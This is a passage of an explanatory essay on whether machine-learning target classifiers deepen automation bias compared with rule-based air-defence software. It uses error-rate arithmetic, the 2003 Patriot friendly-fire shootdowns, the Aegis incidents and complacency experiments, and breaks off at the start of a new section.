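# Do machine-learning classifiers deepen automation bias compared with rule-based combat automation?

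## What is being compared, and what would "deeper" automation bias mean?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a drone operator shows automation bias if he approves a strike on a vehicle that the software has labelled a rocket launcher when the video beside the label shows a water tanker. Armed forces have used labelling software for decades. Older air-defence systems use rule-based classifiers, which apply criteria that engineers wrote. Newer targeting software often contains a learned classifier, usually a neural network, which learns its criteria from labelled examples. Some critics of military AI argue that people will accept a learned classifier's mistakes more readily than a rule-based one's.

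### Automation bias and related terms

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, the user never looks at the contrary evidence within reach. In the strong form, the user sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway. The drone operator who did not glance at the video shows the weak form. He would have shown the strong form if he had seen the tanker and still deferred to the label. The distinction is linked to a disagreement about causes. Some psychologists hold that people use the machine's cue as a shortcut to save effort, whatever they believe about its quality. Others attribute the bias to excessive trust in the machine.

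A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice, as when a missile battery fires at a friendly jet because the console labels it a missile. An omission error means failing to act because the automation gave no alert, as when a sailor notices a small drone on a camera feed but does nothing because no alarm sounded. A classifier can cause either error. If it labels a friendly jet "hostile", the crew may fire on it, and if it labels an attacking drone "bird", they may ignore it.

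Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system's reliability in the present conditions warrants. A crew overtrusts a classifier if it learned to rely on it over desert and relies on it just as much over snow, where the software errs far more often. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in each case and condition. A crew with calibrated trust would rely on the same classifier over desert but check every label over snow. Algorithm aversion, the opposite of overtrust, is the rejection of automated advice that is correct or better than one's own judgement. For example, a gunner who once saw the software mistake a cow for a truck might ignore its next warning, even though that warning is correct. Jovchevski and colleagues point to experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm err later discounted it, even though it outperformed them.

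An observer who watches only the human cannot tell these failings from good judgement. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system detected an apparent American missile launch. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes him as the person most people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. Petrov was right because the alarm was false. If missiles had been on their way, the same decision would have been a disastrous case of algorithm aversion. Any measure of automation bias therefore needs a record of when the machine was wrong.

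### How each classifier arrives at a label

A radar watching the sky around an air base sends out pulses and measures the direction and delay of the echoes, which together give the position of whatever reflected them. Tracking software joins successive echoes into a track, a record of one moving object with its estimated speed, height and heading. A separate device sends the object a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft with a working transponder returns a valid code. The rule-based classifier then compares the track and any reply with its criteria. One rule, with thresholds invented here for illustration, might label the object a hostile missile if it flies faster than 300 metres a second, descends more steeply than 10 degrees, heads for the base and has returned no valid code.

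A friendly jet that returns fast and steep with a broken transponder meets all four conditions, so the rule mislabels it. An engineer can later use the log to find which conditions the jet met and change the rule. In principle, a crew that knows the rule can also anticipate the mistake and consider whether any fast track without a code might be a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

Nobody writes such a rule for a learned classifier. Engineers collect thousands of images, and people label each one as, say, tank, truck or bus. The computer stores each image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness or colour of each point. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in successive layers, using a very large set of adjustable values called weights, and produces one raw score for each label. The weights start random, so the first labels are worthless. The training program compares each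 output with the human label, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The engineers then keep the weights fixed and run the network on unlabelled images.

A last step turns the raw scores into confidence scores, numbers between 0 and 1 that the software attaches to its labels. The usual function, softmax, takes the exponential of each raw score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials of all of them:

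p(label) = exp(z of that label) / sum of exp(z) over all labels

where z is the raw score. If the raw scores for tank, truck and bus are 4, 2 and 1, the confidence scores come to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the operator's screen shows "tank, 0.84".

A score of 0.84 for "tank" may not equal the chance that the object is a tank. It would if about 84% of all images scored near 0.84 were labelled correctly. If only 60% are, the scores are too high. The scores are also calculated so that they add up to 1 across the network's labels. If the only labels are tank, truck and bus, the network must classify a combine harvester as one of these, and it can give "tank" a high score.

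A network of this kind differs from a rule-based system in that no engineer chose its criteria, and no one can read them off the weights as they could read a rule. People sometimes loosely describe the contrast as one between deterministic and unpredictable machines, but with its weights fixed, such a network ordinarily gives the same scores for the same image.

The type of classifier also does not determine the human's role. Software of either type can wait for approval, act unless someone stops it, or act alone. A fair comparison holds that arrangement constant. Otherwise, a person who has two seconds to veto a learned classifier's decision will look more biased than one who has two minutes to approve a rule-based classifier's decision, for reasons unrelated to the type of classifier.

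### A measure of "deeper"

Let N be the number of classifications, e the machine's error rate, and f the rate of following wrong advice, meaning the share of the machine's errors that the human accepts. Then

uncaught errors = N × e × f

The claim that learned classifiers deepen automation bias is a claim about f. It can be true while the number of uncaught errors falls, and false while that number climbs. Some invented figures show how:

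| Case | N | e | f | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based classifier | 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 30 |
| Learned classifier, same workload | 1,000 | 2% | 60% | 12 |
| Learned classifier, five times the workload | 5,000 | 2% | 60% | 60 |

Between the first two rows, automation bias doubles but uncaught errors fall by more than half. With these error rates and an equal workload, no amount of bias could cancel the gain, because a crew that accepted every label from the learned classifier would let through 20 errors, still fewer than the 30 in the first row. For equal workloads, this holds whenever the new error rate is below the old error rate multiplied by the old f. In the third row, the crew and the machine are unchanged, but the result reverses because the army asks for more labels.

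In practice the three quantities affect one another. A larger N leaves less time for each check, which can raise f. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, describes a front with more targets than any operator can review, so that human approval becomes a formality. A lower e may also raise f, if people check less as a machine becomes more reliable.

Jovchevski and colleagues recount an early experiment that measured f directly. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly told them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of these pilots, 75% complied, while 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The second figure matters as much as the first because it shows how often pilots went wrong without the automation. An ideal test of the present question would similarly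 give one group a rule-based aid and the other a learned aid, with the same wrong advice from both.

Outside such experiments, f needs careful interpretation. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within the operator's reach, and they exclude cases in which an unreasonable workload left no chance to use it. A simple count of accepted errors includes the cases they would exclude. So f could be higher with a learned classifier because crews defer more, because its errors leave fewer traces, or because commanders pair it with a faster tempo. Only the first of these is deeper automation bias in the strict sense, though the distinction makes no difference to the people struck.

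Rejecting the machine has its price too. Let r be the share of correct labels that the crew rejects, and suppose that every such rejection leads to a wrong decision. The total of wrong decisions is then

N × (e × f + (1 − e) × r)

A suspicious crew using the classifier with a 2% error rate might accept only a fifth of its errors but reject a tenth of its correct labels. Over 1,000 classifications, the crew would make 4 mistakes by following the machine and 98 by overruling it. Full deference would have led to 20. This count gives bombing a bus and missing a tank equal weight, which no decent commander would do, but it shows why relying more heavily on a better machine may be justified. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) traces automation bias to a false belief that software surpasses human abilities. But software does surpass them for some tasks and conditions,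 and in those cases a high acceptance rate reflects calibrated trust.

### The argument that learned classifiers make it worse

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, makes the case at length in an April 2026 report urging Congress to legislate. It starts with two rule-based systems, the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air and missile defence system, which both run on deterministic "IF-THEN" code, a phrase it takes from the journalist Sydney Freedberg. ARI concedes that these systems have caused tragic accidents, but says engineers could afterwards trace the logic that produced them. It describes modern systems as "trained, not programmed", and says they fail in ways their designers cannot predict when conditions differ from those of their training. ARI argues that the history of air defence, including the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft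 in 2003, shows a habit of approving whatever the machine proposes, and it expects modern AI to strengthen that habit. It draws in part on *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), which lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and the erosion of human oversight among the new risks of AI-powered weapons.

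Joseph Chapa, a research fellow at the Applied Ethics Center of the University of Massachusetts Boston, made a narrower case to Congress on 16 September 2026, as one of five witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, he said that statistical AI fails differently from traditional software, that small changes in the input can shift the output, and that people may find it hard to reconstruct how the system reached a recommendation. These points are about the machine, so a conclusion about trust needs a further step.

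Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Learned classifiers are usually right. In testimony to the same commission eight years earlier, published as CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said that classifiers trained on large data sets can be very accurate, often more so than humans. A crew that checks label after label and finds each one correct has less and less reason to check the next.
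2. Their failures are therefore rarer, and crews get little practice in catching them. An operator who sees 50 labels a shift meets five errors per shift at an error rate of 10%. At 0.2% he meets one every ten shifts.
3. Their failures are stranger. ARI cites a demonstration in which strips of tape on a stop sign led an image classifier to read it, with confidence, as a speed-limit sign. No driver would make that mistake, so no driver would think to look out for it.
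4. They are opaque. The operator sees a label and perhaps a number, with no list of conditions to compare against the scene, and even the designers cannot say in full why the network gave that label.

Proponents conclude from these premises that f will rise. The first two give a reason to expect less checking. Strangeness and opacity are supposed to make the remaining checks less effective, because the crew does not know what to look for. But they could also have the opposite effect, since an operator who has seen a bizarre error, or who cannot find out why the machine recommends firing, might trust it less.

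Much of ARI's evidence concerns e. Its main military example is Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects of interest in drone and satellite imagery. Maven's image-recognition component had been trained on imagery of Afghanistan. When US personnel tried to use it to follow refugee movements at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it was of little use until they added Ukrainian images to the training data. This difference between the conditions a classifier was trained on and those in which it is used is called distribution shift, and it raises the error rate. By ARI's account, though, the users noticed the problem. ARI's example of human deference is Patriot, which is rule-based. Patriot can show that f is high with rule-based software, but finding out whether f is even higher with classifiers requires a comparison between the two.

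### The reply: uncertainty outputs and testing

Someone can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion by arguing that crews don't have to take a learned classifier's labels at face value.

One part of the reply rests on uncertainty outputs, such as confidence scores and similar signals of doubt. A simple rule-based classifier of the kind described above gives clear and borderline cases the same label. A learned classifier can attach a number to each label, so the operator can focus on the doubtful ones. Jovchevski and colleagues, summarising a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, report that automation bias tends to increase when users lack confidence feedback on each trial. The gain could be large. Suppose a classifier makes 20 errors in 1,000 labels, and 15 of them fall among the 100 labels with the lowest scores. A crew that checks only those 100, and checks them well, brings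 f down to 25% with a tenth of the work. This gain depends on the errors clustering where the scores are low. ARI denies that they do so under distribution shift, where it expects confident but wrong outputs.

The other part rests on testing. If engineers measure a classifier's error rate over desert, snow and city, by day and by night, and against decoys, commanders can learn where to rely on it, and instructors can show crews its typical mistakes before combat. ARI itself proposes a version of this, asking Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The certification would include a model card, a standard document that lists the assessments performed, the training data, the known failure modes and the appropriate uses. ARI's other main proposal, a legal minimum of five seconds for human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, addresses time pressure,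 which affects crews with either kind of classifier. Testing would reduce e where engineers repair the faults they find, and f where crews learn from the results. How well it works depends on how closely the tests resemble the war. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees. They were writing about general-purpose AI such as chatbots, but an army that trains its classifier on one theatre and fights in another has the same difficulty.

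## How did crews come to trust rule-based systems that were wrong?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard. ARI uses these shootdowns as its example of people deferring to a machine. In the first, a Patriot crew fired at an aircraft that the software had mislabelled. In the second, an officer unintentionally triggered a launch.

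### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning at night to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when the Patriot missile hit it, according to the British board of inquiry (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, but their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, heading straight at them.

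The software assigned that label based on flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending jet met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

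The crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, most likely because its power supply had failed without a cockpit warning. Their equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted code, was working, but the battery had no codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power could presumably not have answered in Mode 1 either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked a wide picture of the airspace. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement.

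The only checks left were to ask the neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to headquarters, or to wait. The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, and the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms.

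The Tornado shootdown is a doubtful example of automation bias in the strict sense, because the Patriot crew had little evidence against the label. It still counts towards f, since the crew accepted the machine's error. US Central Command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board treated the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, which also included the classification criteria and the crew's training.

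### The F/A-18

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and later studied the shootdowns for the Army. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

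On 2 April the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, and he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. Because they were, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker picked up the F/A-18 where the ballistic missile should have been.

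On this account, a false track met the criteria for a ballistic missile; the jet itself never did, but it was in the wrong place. It is also unclear whether the director decided to act on the label, since he was mistaken about the batteries' mode. An Army board still recommended a reprimand because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias.

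A military investigation put more emphasis on the operators' role. It concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile, according to a December 2004 news report by Thomas Ricks that the AI Incident Database reproduces. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that false trajectories of this kind arose when Patriot radars stood close together and tracked the same aircraft. If so, the second battery's agreement was weak evidence of a missile, because the same interference could have produced what both displays showed.

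### How an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms

Misreadings on this scale were rare compared with how often Patriot radars observed friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units in the war, and estimated that there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles.

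An illustration with an invented error rate shows why this matters. Suppose the software misreads one in 100,000 observations of friendly aircraft as a missile. It is then right about friendly aircraft 99.999% of the time. Over a million observations it still produces

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false missiles

which is more than the nine real ones. If the software also labels every real missile correctly, the chance that a "missile" label is right is 9 / (9 + 10), or 47%.

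The answer depends on how many missiles are fired. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a Central Command spokesperson who counted six more Iraqi missiles that the batteries did not engage because of where the missiles were going to land. The second and third rows below include these six, and the last row assumes a much heavier attack.

| Illustration | Observations of friendly aircraft | False missiles | Real missiles | "Missile" labels that are right |
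|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles engaged in Iraq | 1 million | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| With the six others | 1 million | 10 | 15 | 60% |
| The same, with more flights | 3 million | 30 | 15 | 33% |
| Heavy missile attack | 1 million | 10 | 900 | 99% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. A crew that fires at every "missile" label will almost always be right in the heavy attack but often wrong in Iraq, where the same habit amounts to overtrust. The arithmetic is rough, because successive observations of one jet with a dead transponder are not independent, so ten misreadings might involve only one or two aircraft. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar judgement about the real system. It described the operating protocol as largely automatic and said the operators had learned in training to trust the software. It thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match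 for a war with 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

Hawley traces the mismatch to the origins of the automatic mode. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, an American system from the early 1970s designed to stop a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and classification mistakes are much more likely.

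The Army did not trust Patriot's automatic mode when it fielded the system in the 1980s, and its guidance told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews did use it against Iraqi Scuds, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to manage each step of the engagement. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none ended in a shootdown, and the Army came home very confident. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. In 1992 Hawley described the dangers of relying on automatic mode in an unpublished paper and tried without success to persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

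Patriot crews' trust in their software in 2003 therefore came at least partly from instruction and from the Army's memory of an earlier war. The crews could overtrust it without the long personal experience of correct labels that people usually assume in the argument about learned classifiers.

Distrusting the system also carried risks. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own judgement, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission. In Hawley's view, the new rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop.

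### Did the crews know the rules?

After the loss of the Tornado, investigators could trace the software's logic, which ARI says is possible with rule-based systems. They established which criteria the aircraft had met and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. But the Defense Science Board found that the friendly-fire incidents of 2003 generally involved complex chains of events, and that investigators often had too little data to determine the exact causes. Being able to read the code is of limited use when investigators don't know what data went into it.

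Many people knew something was wrong before the shootdowns. Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Ding quotes Paul Scharre's finding that operational testing had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army had neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operator training. Lieutenant Nathan White, the F/A-18 pilot who died, had written in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003).

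The crew deciding whether to fire on the Tornado had not been trained on this. They saw the symbol for a missile. An engineer could have read the rule behind it, but for that minute the crew were in much the same position as someone using a learned classifier, with a label and no explanation for it.

Written rules have the advantage that instructors can teach them. Hawley reports that after 2003, Army training came to include incidents like the two shootdowns, and that instructors showed trainees how to query the system to confirm or refute its classifications. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that operators can exercise meaningful control only if they understand how a system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses in classifying tracks. This is easier to teach with rule-based software, but the Army had fielded Patriot for almost twenty years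 before it taught crews to question the system's labels in this way.

Even with perfect knowledge of the rule, the Patriot crew would have needed another source of information or more time to tell whether they were facing a missile or a jet with a dead transponder.

### The Army and the Navy

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot from a ship. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the two in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both can identify a track from its position, speed, IFF reply and other data. Both can leave the decision to fire to a person, or fire on their own at threats that meet set parameters.

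The Army and Navy used these functions differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's practice as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human.

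If they are right, crews can defer to similar rule-based software to very different degrees, so a comparison between rule-based and learned classifiers must hold the organisation constant. But their evidence of Navy scepticism is less clear than their labels suggest. In a 1991 training manual they quote, the Navy warned sailors that IFF equipment may malfunction, but in the same passage it told those who were short of time and had no correct reply to assume that the contact was an enemy. A Patriot crew following that advice with the Tornado on its display would also have assumed it was an enemy.

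Kahn and colleagues use the case of the cruiser USS Vincennes to show that favouring human judgement over a machine can also cause deaths. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz, the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Altitude data from the ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Kahn and colleagues add that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, whereas Ding mentions only the altitude data.

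The crew may have misread the correct output rather than rejected it, so this may not be a case of algorithm aversion. Ding points out that the display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to subtract successive readings themselves, in combat, with about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance and the decision to fire. He also gives a reconstruction in which Aegis automatically assigned the airliner a new track number and transferred its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have received accurate figures for the wrong aircraft, which was descending, and relied on them without knowing that the number had been reassigned.

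A more recent accident further complicates the contrast between the services. On 22 December 2024, the month after Kahn and colleagues published their study, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which describes the Navy's investigation, reports that the jet was mistaken for an anti-ship cruise missile of the kind Yemen's Houthi movement had been firing at the group. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. Similarly, neither the Tornado's crew nor the battery that fired at it had known of a fault in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly.

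Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, so he had contrary evidence within reach, while the crew that fired on the Tornado had almost none. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group first realised something was seriously wrong when its legal officer noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile. It is unclear whether the software or the sailors first assigned the missile label, and this would be a commission error of the kind seen with Patriot only if the software did.

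### Ding's rival explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces the main cause to how the software was developed, years before these crews used it. Defence contractors have traditionally built military software by the waterfall model, in which officials fix the requirements, the contractor designs and writes the software, and operators try it only near the end, when a redesign would cost too much. As a result, the software enters service with confusing displays and with faults that testers have already found.

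Ding's evidence on Aegis comes partly from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built the system. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier systems, and in the 1970s he argued so fiercely for the missing altitude indicator that he ended up screaming at his boss. By his account, the contractor wrote a requirements document and the Navy came back for one meeting of a few hours. The official report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. On Patriot, Ding cites a 1991 failure in which a timing error stopped a battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

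Ding and Hawley agree about much of this. Hawley told Ding that the acquisition process was the greatest obstacle to safer Patriot operations in Iraq. But Hawley also blames the Army for naive trust and poor preparation, while Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk substantially with so little time and information. The Tornado shootdown partly supports both views. Tighter criteria from the programmers might have prevented the false label, and a crew that waited would probably have seen it change. Ding's explanation fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well, and he accepts that developers would have struggled to discover the false tracks in advance. His alternative is for developers and users to revise software together, but his only example is a planning tool for the 2021 Kabul airlift. The tool's success over 17 days suggests that the method can work, but is little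 evidence that it prevents shootdowns.

If Ding is even partly right, a high f reflects both the operator's psychology and whether the display gives the operator any way to find the error. An army that replaces a rule-based classifier with a learned one may also change the display and the contractor, and any change in f could come from those.

### What "deeper" bias would have to exceed

The combat record is not enough to calculate f. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in 2003 were against friendly aircraft. That gives the share of engagements that were wrong, but calculating f also requires the number of false missile labels that crews saw, including those they rejected. If there were only two, f was 100%. If there were ten, as in the first row of the illustration, it was 20%, and with 30 it was about 7%. The F/A-18 might not belong in the calculation, because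 the director never meant to fire.

Users of learned classifiers should be compared with the Patriot crews in the record, who had a minute to decide, a symbol without reasons and instructions to trust it. A comparison with an imagined crew that knew every rule and had time to apply it would be misleading. Anyone claiming that learned classifiers deepen the bias has to show that they raise f above the level of the real crews when time, training and display are the same.

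Machine-learning classifiers may have little room to deepen automation bias. Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Such a crew already accepts all of the system's errors, so a classifier can't make it accept more. If classifiers deepen automation bias, the effect should be easiest to find among operators who still check the system's output, such as those the Army taught after 2003 to question Patriot's labels.

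## Do people check less as a machine becomes more reliable?

Psychologists call it complacency when people monitor or cross-check a machine too little. It can lead to both omission and commission errors, and it is close to the weak form of automation bias, in which the user never looks at the contrary evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. If they are right, a user can miss a machine's errors just by being busy with something else, even without any false belief about the machine.

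The argument that learned classifiers deepen automation bias assumes that they are usually right and that crews therefore stop checking them. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested whether people stop checking a machine that is usually right, mostly using simulated cockpits and inspection tasks.

### Steady automation and competing tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a PC-based flight simulation. In four half-hour sessions, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. In some conditions, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. In others, the share switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes,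 participants with the constant routine caught far fewer of its misses than participants with the switching one.

This experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability. Some people in the steady conditions worked with an automated routine that was consistently poor, so the result doesn't by itself show that people check a better machine less. One explanation is that people stop watching once a machine's behaviour becomes familiar, and start again when its performance visibly changes.

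The participants' other tasks mattered too. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when people only had to monitor, they caught the misses very efficiently, and variations in the routine's reliability made no difference. This counts against the idea that reliable automation makes people careless under all conditions, and suggests that people with several jobs take their attention away from the one that seems to need it least. A missile crew that also has to work a radio and manage its launchers is more like the participants who were flying the aircraft, while an analyst who only checks labels is more like those who were only monitoring. However, a half-hour session is weak evidence of how well the analyst would do at the end of a night shift.

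### Very reliable systems and the first failure

Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, tested the effect of high reliability more directly. In two dissertation studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching a display for failures. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. With highly reliable systems, monitoring kept getting worse as participants gained experience. The difficulty of the monitoring task was also one of the strongest influences, with worse performance on more demanding displays. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) describe two studies of the same design in a journal article. Scerbo supervised the dissertation, so the two works probably report the same experiments and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

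Bailey also found that trust rose with reliability and that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. The most obvious explanation is that reliability increases trust and trust makes people monitor less carefully, but poor monitoring could also partly explain the trust, because someone who rarely looks at the display sees few failures and so has little reason to lose trust.

In one of the two studies, Bailey tested whether participants could detect a single failure over three sessions. This is the most important case for a very accurate classifier, and it is difficult to study. Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for camouflaged targets, with cues that pointed to some of the targets. The cues were either 100% or 75% reliable. Because the perfect cues made no errors, they couldn't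 be used to measure how many errors people would accept. The 75% cues produced many errors to measure but were far less reliable than the classifiers in the argument.

An experimenter can get around this by running a perfect machine for a long time and then making it fail once, but each participant then supplies only one observation. If 8 out of 16 people accepted the wrong cue, the estimate of f, the rate of following wrong advice, would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 75%. A second failure wouldn't double the data, because participants who noticed the first are no longer comparable to people who have only seen the machine work. Several experiments have found that even one failure can sharply reduce trust. Researchers use the term "first-failure effect" when people respond more weakly to the first failure than to later ones.

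So f can change from one error to the next for the same person with the same machine. An operator has no reason to check before the first error, but afterwards knows that the machine can fail. How much this matters depends on how often crews see more than one error, which the error rate determines.

### What a clean record can teach a crew

Suppose a classifier makes one error in every 500 labels, at random, and an operator sees 200 of its labels. At the 50 labels a shift used earlier, this would take four shifts. The chance that any one label is correct is 0.998, so the chance that all 200 are correct is

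0.998^200 ≈ 0.67

Two in three operators will therefore finish without seeing an error, even if they check every label perfectly. The next table gives the same calculation for other error rates.

| True error rate | Expected errors in 200 labels | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 1% | 2 | 13% |
| 0.2% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 96% |

An operator using the machine with a 10% error rate will find out within a shift or so that it makes mistakes, but most operators using the one with a 0.2% error rate will have the same experience as if it were perfect.

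A clean record does rule out very high error rates. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to work out how high the error rate could still be. If the error rate is e, the chance of n correct labels in a row is (1 − e)^n. The rule looks for the value of e at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

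e ≈ 3/n

After 200 labels without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/200, or 1.5%. At that confidence level, the operator can't rule out an error rate more than seven times the true rate of 0.2%. Lowering the limit to 0.2% would take 1,500 labels without an error, and a machine with that error rate has only a 5% chance of producing such a run.

Seeing an error doesn't help operators much either. If 100 operators with identical machines each see 200 labels, about 67 will see no errors, 27 will see one and 6 will see two or more. Those who see none would conclude that the machine never fails, those who see one would estimate the error rate at 0.5%, and those who see two or more would put it at 1% or higher, which is at least five times the true rate. The first group is at risk of overtrust and the last of algorithm aversion. They couldn't tell from their own experience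 who was right. They would have to pool their records, or get the error rate from someone who had tested the machine on many more cases.

These figures also show how the first-failure effect could raise f as machines improve. With the 10% machine, an operator who sees 200 labels meets about 20 errors, of which one is the first, so first errors make up 5% of the total. With the 0.2% machine, only a third of operators meet any error, and about 82% of all the errors that operators meet are first errors. Now suppose that people accept 80% of first errors and 30% of later ones, whichever machine they use. These rates are invented, but they give

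- for the 10% machine, f = 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 30% ≈ 33%
- for the 0.2% machine, f = 0.82 × 80% + 0.18 × 30% ≈ 71%

The rate of following wrong advice more than doubles, although operators respond to a first or a later error the same way in both cases. The real difference could be larger, because an operator who sees one error every ten shifts may no longer be wary when the next one comes.

### Noticing that a machine has got worse

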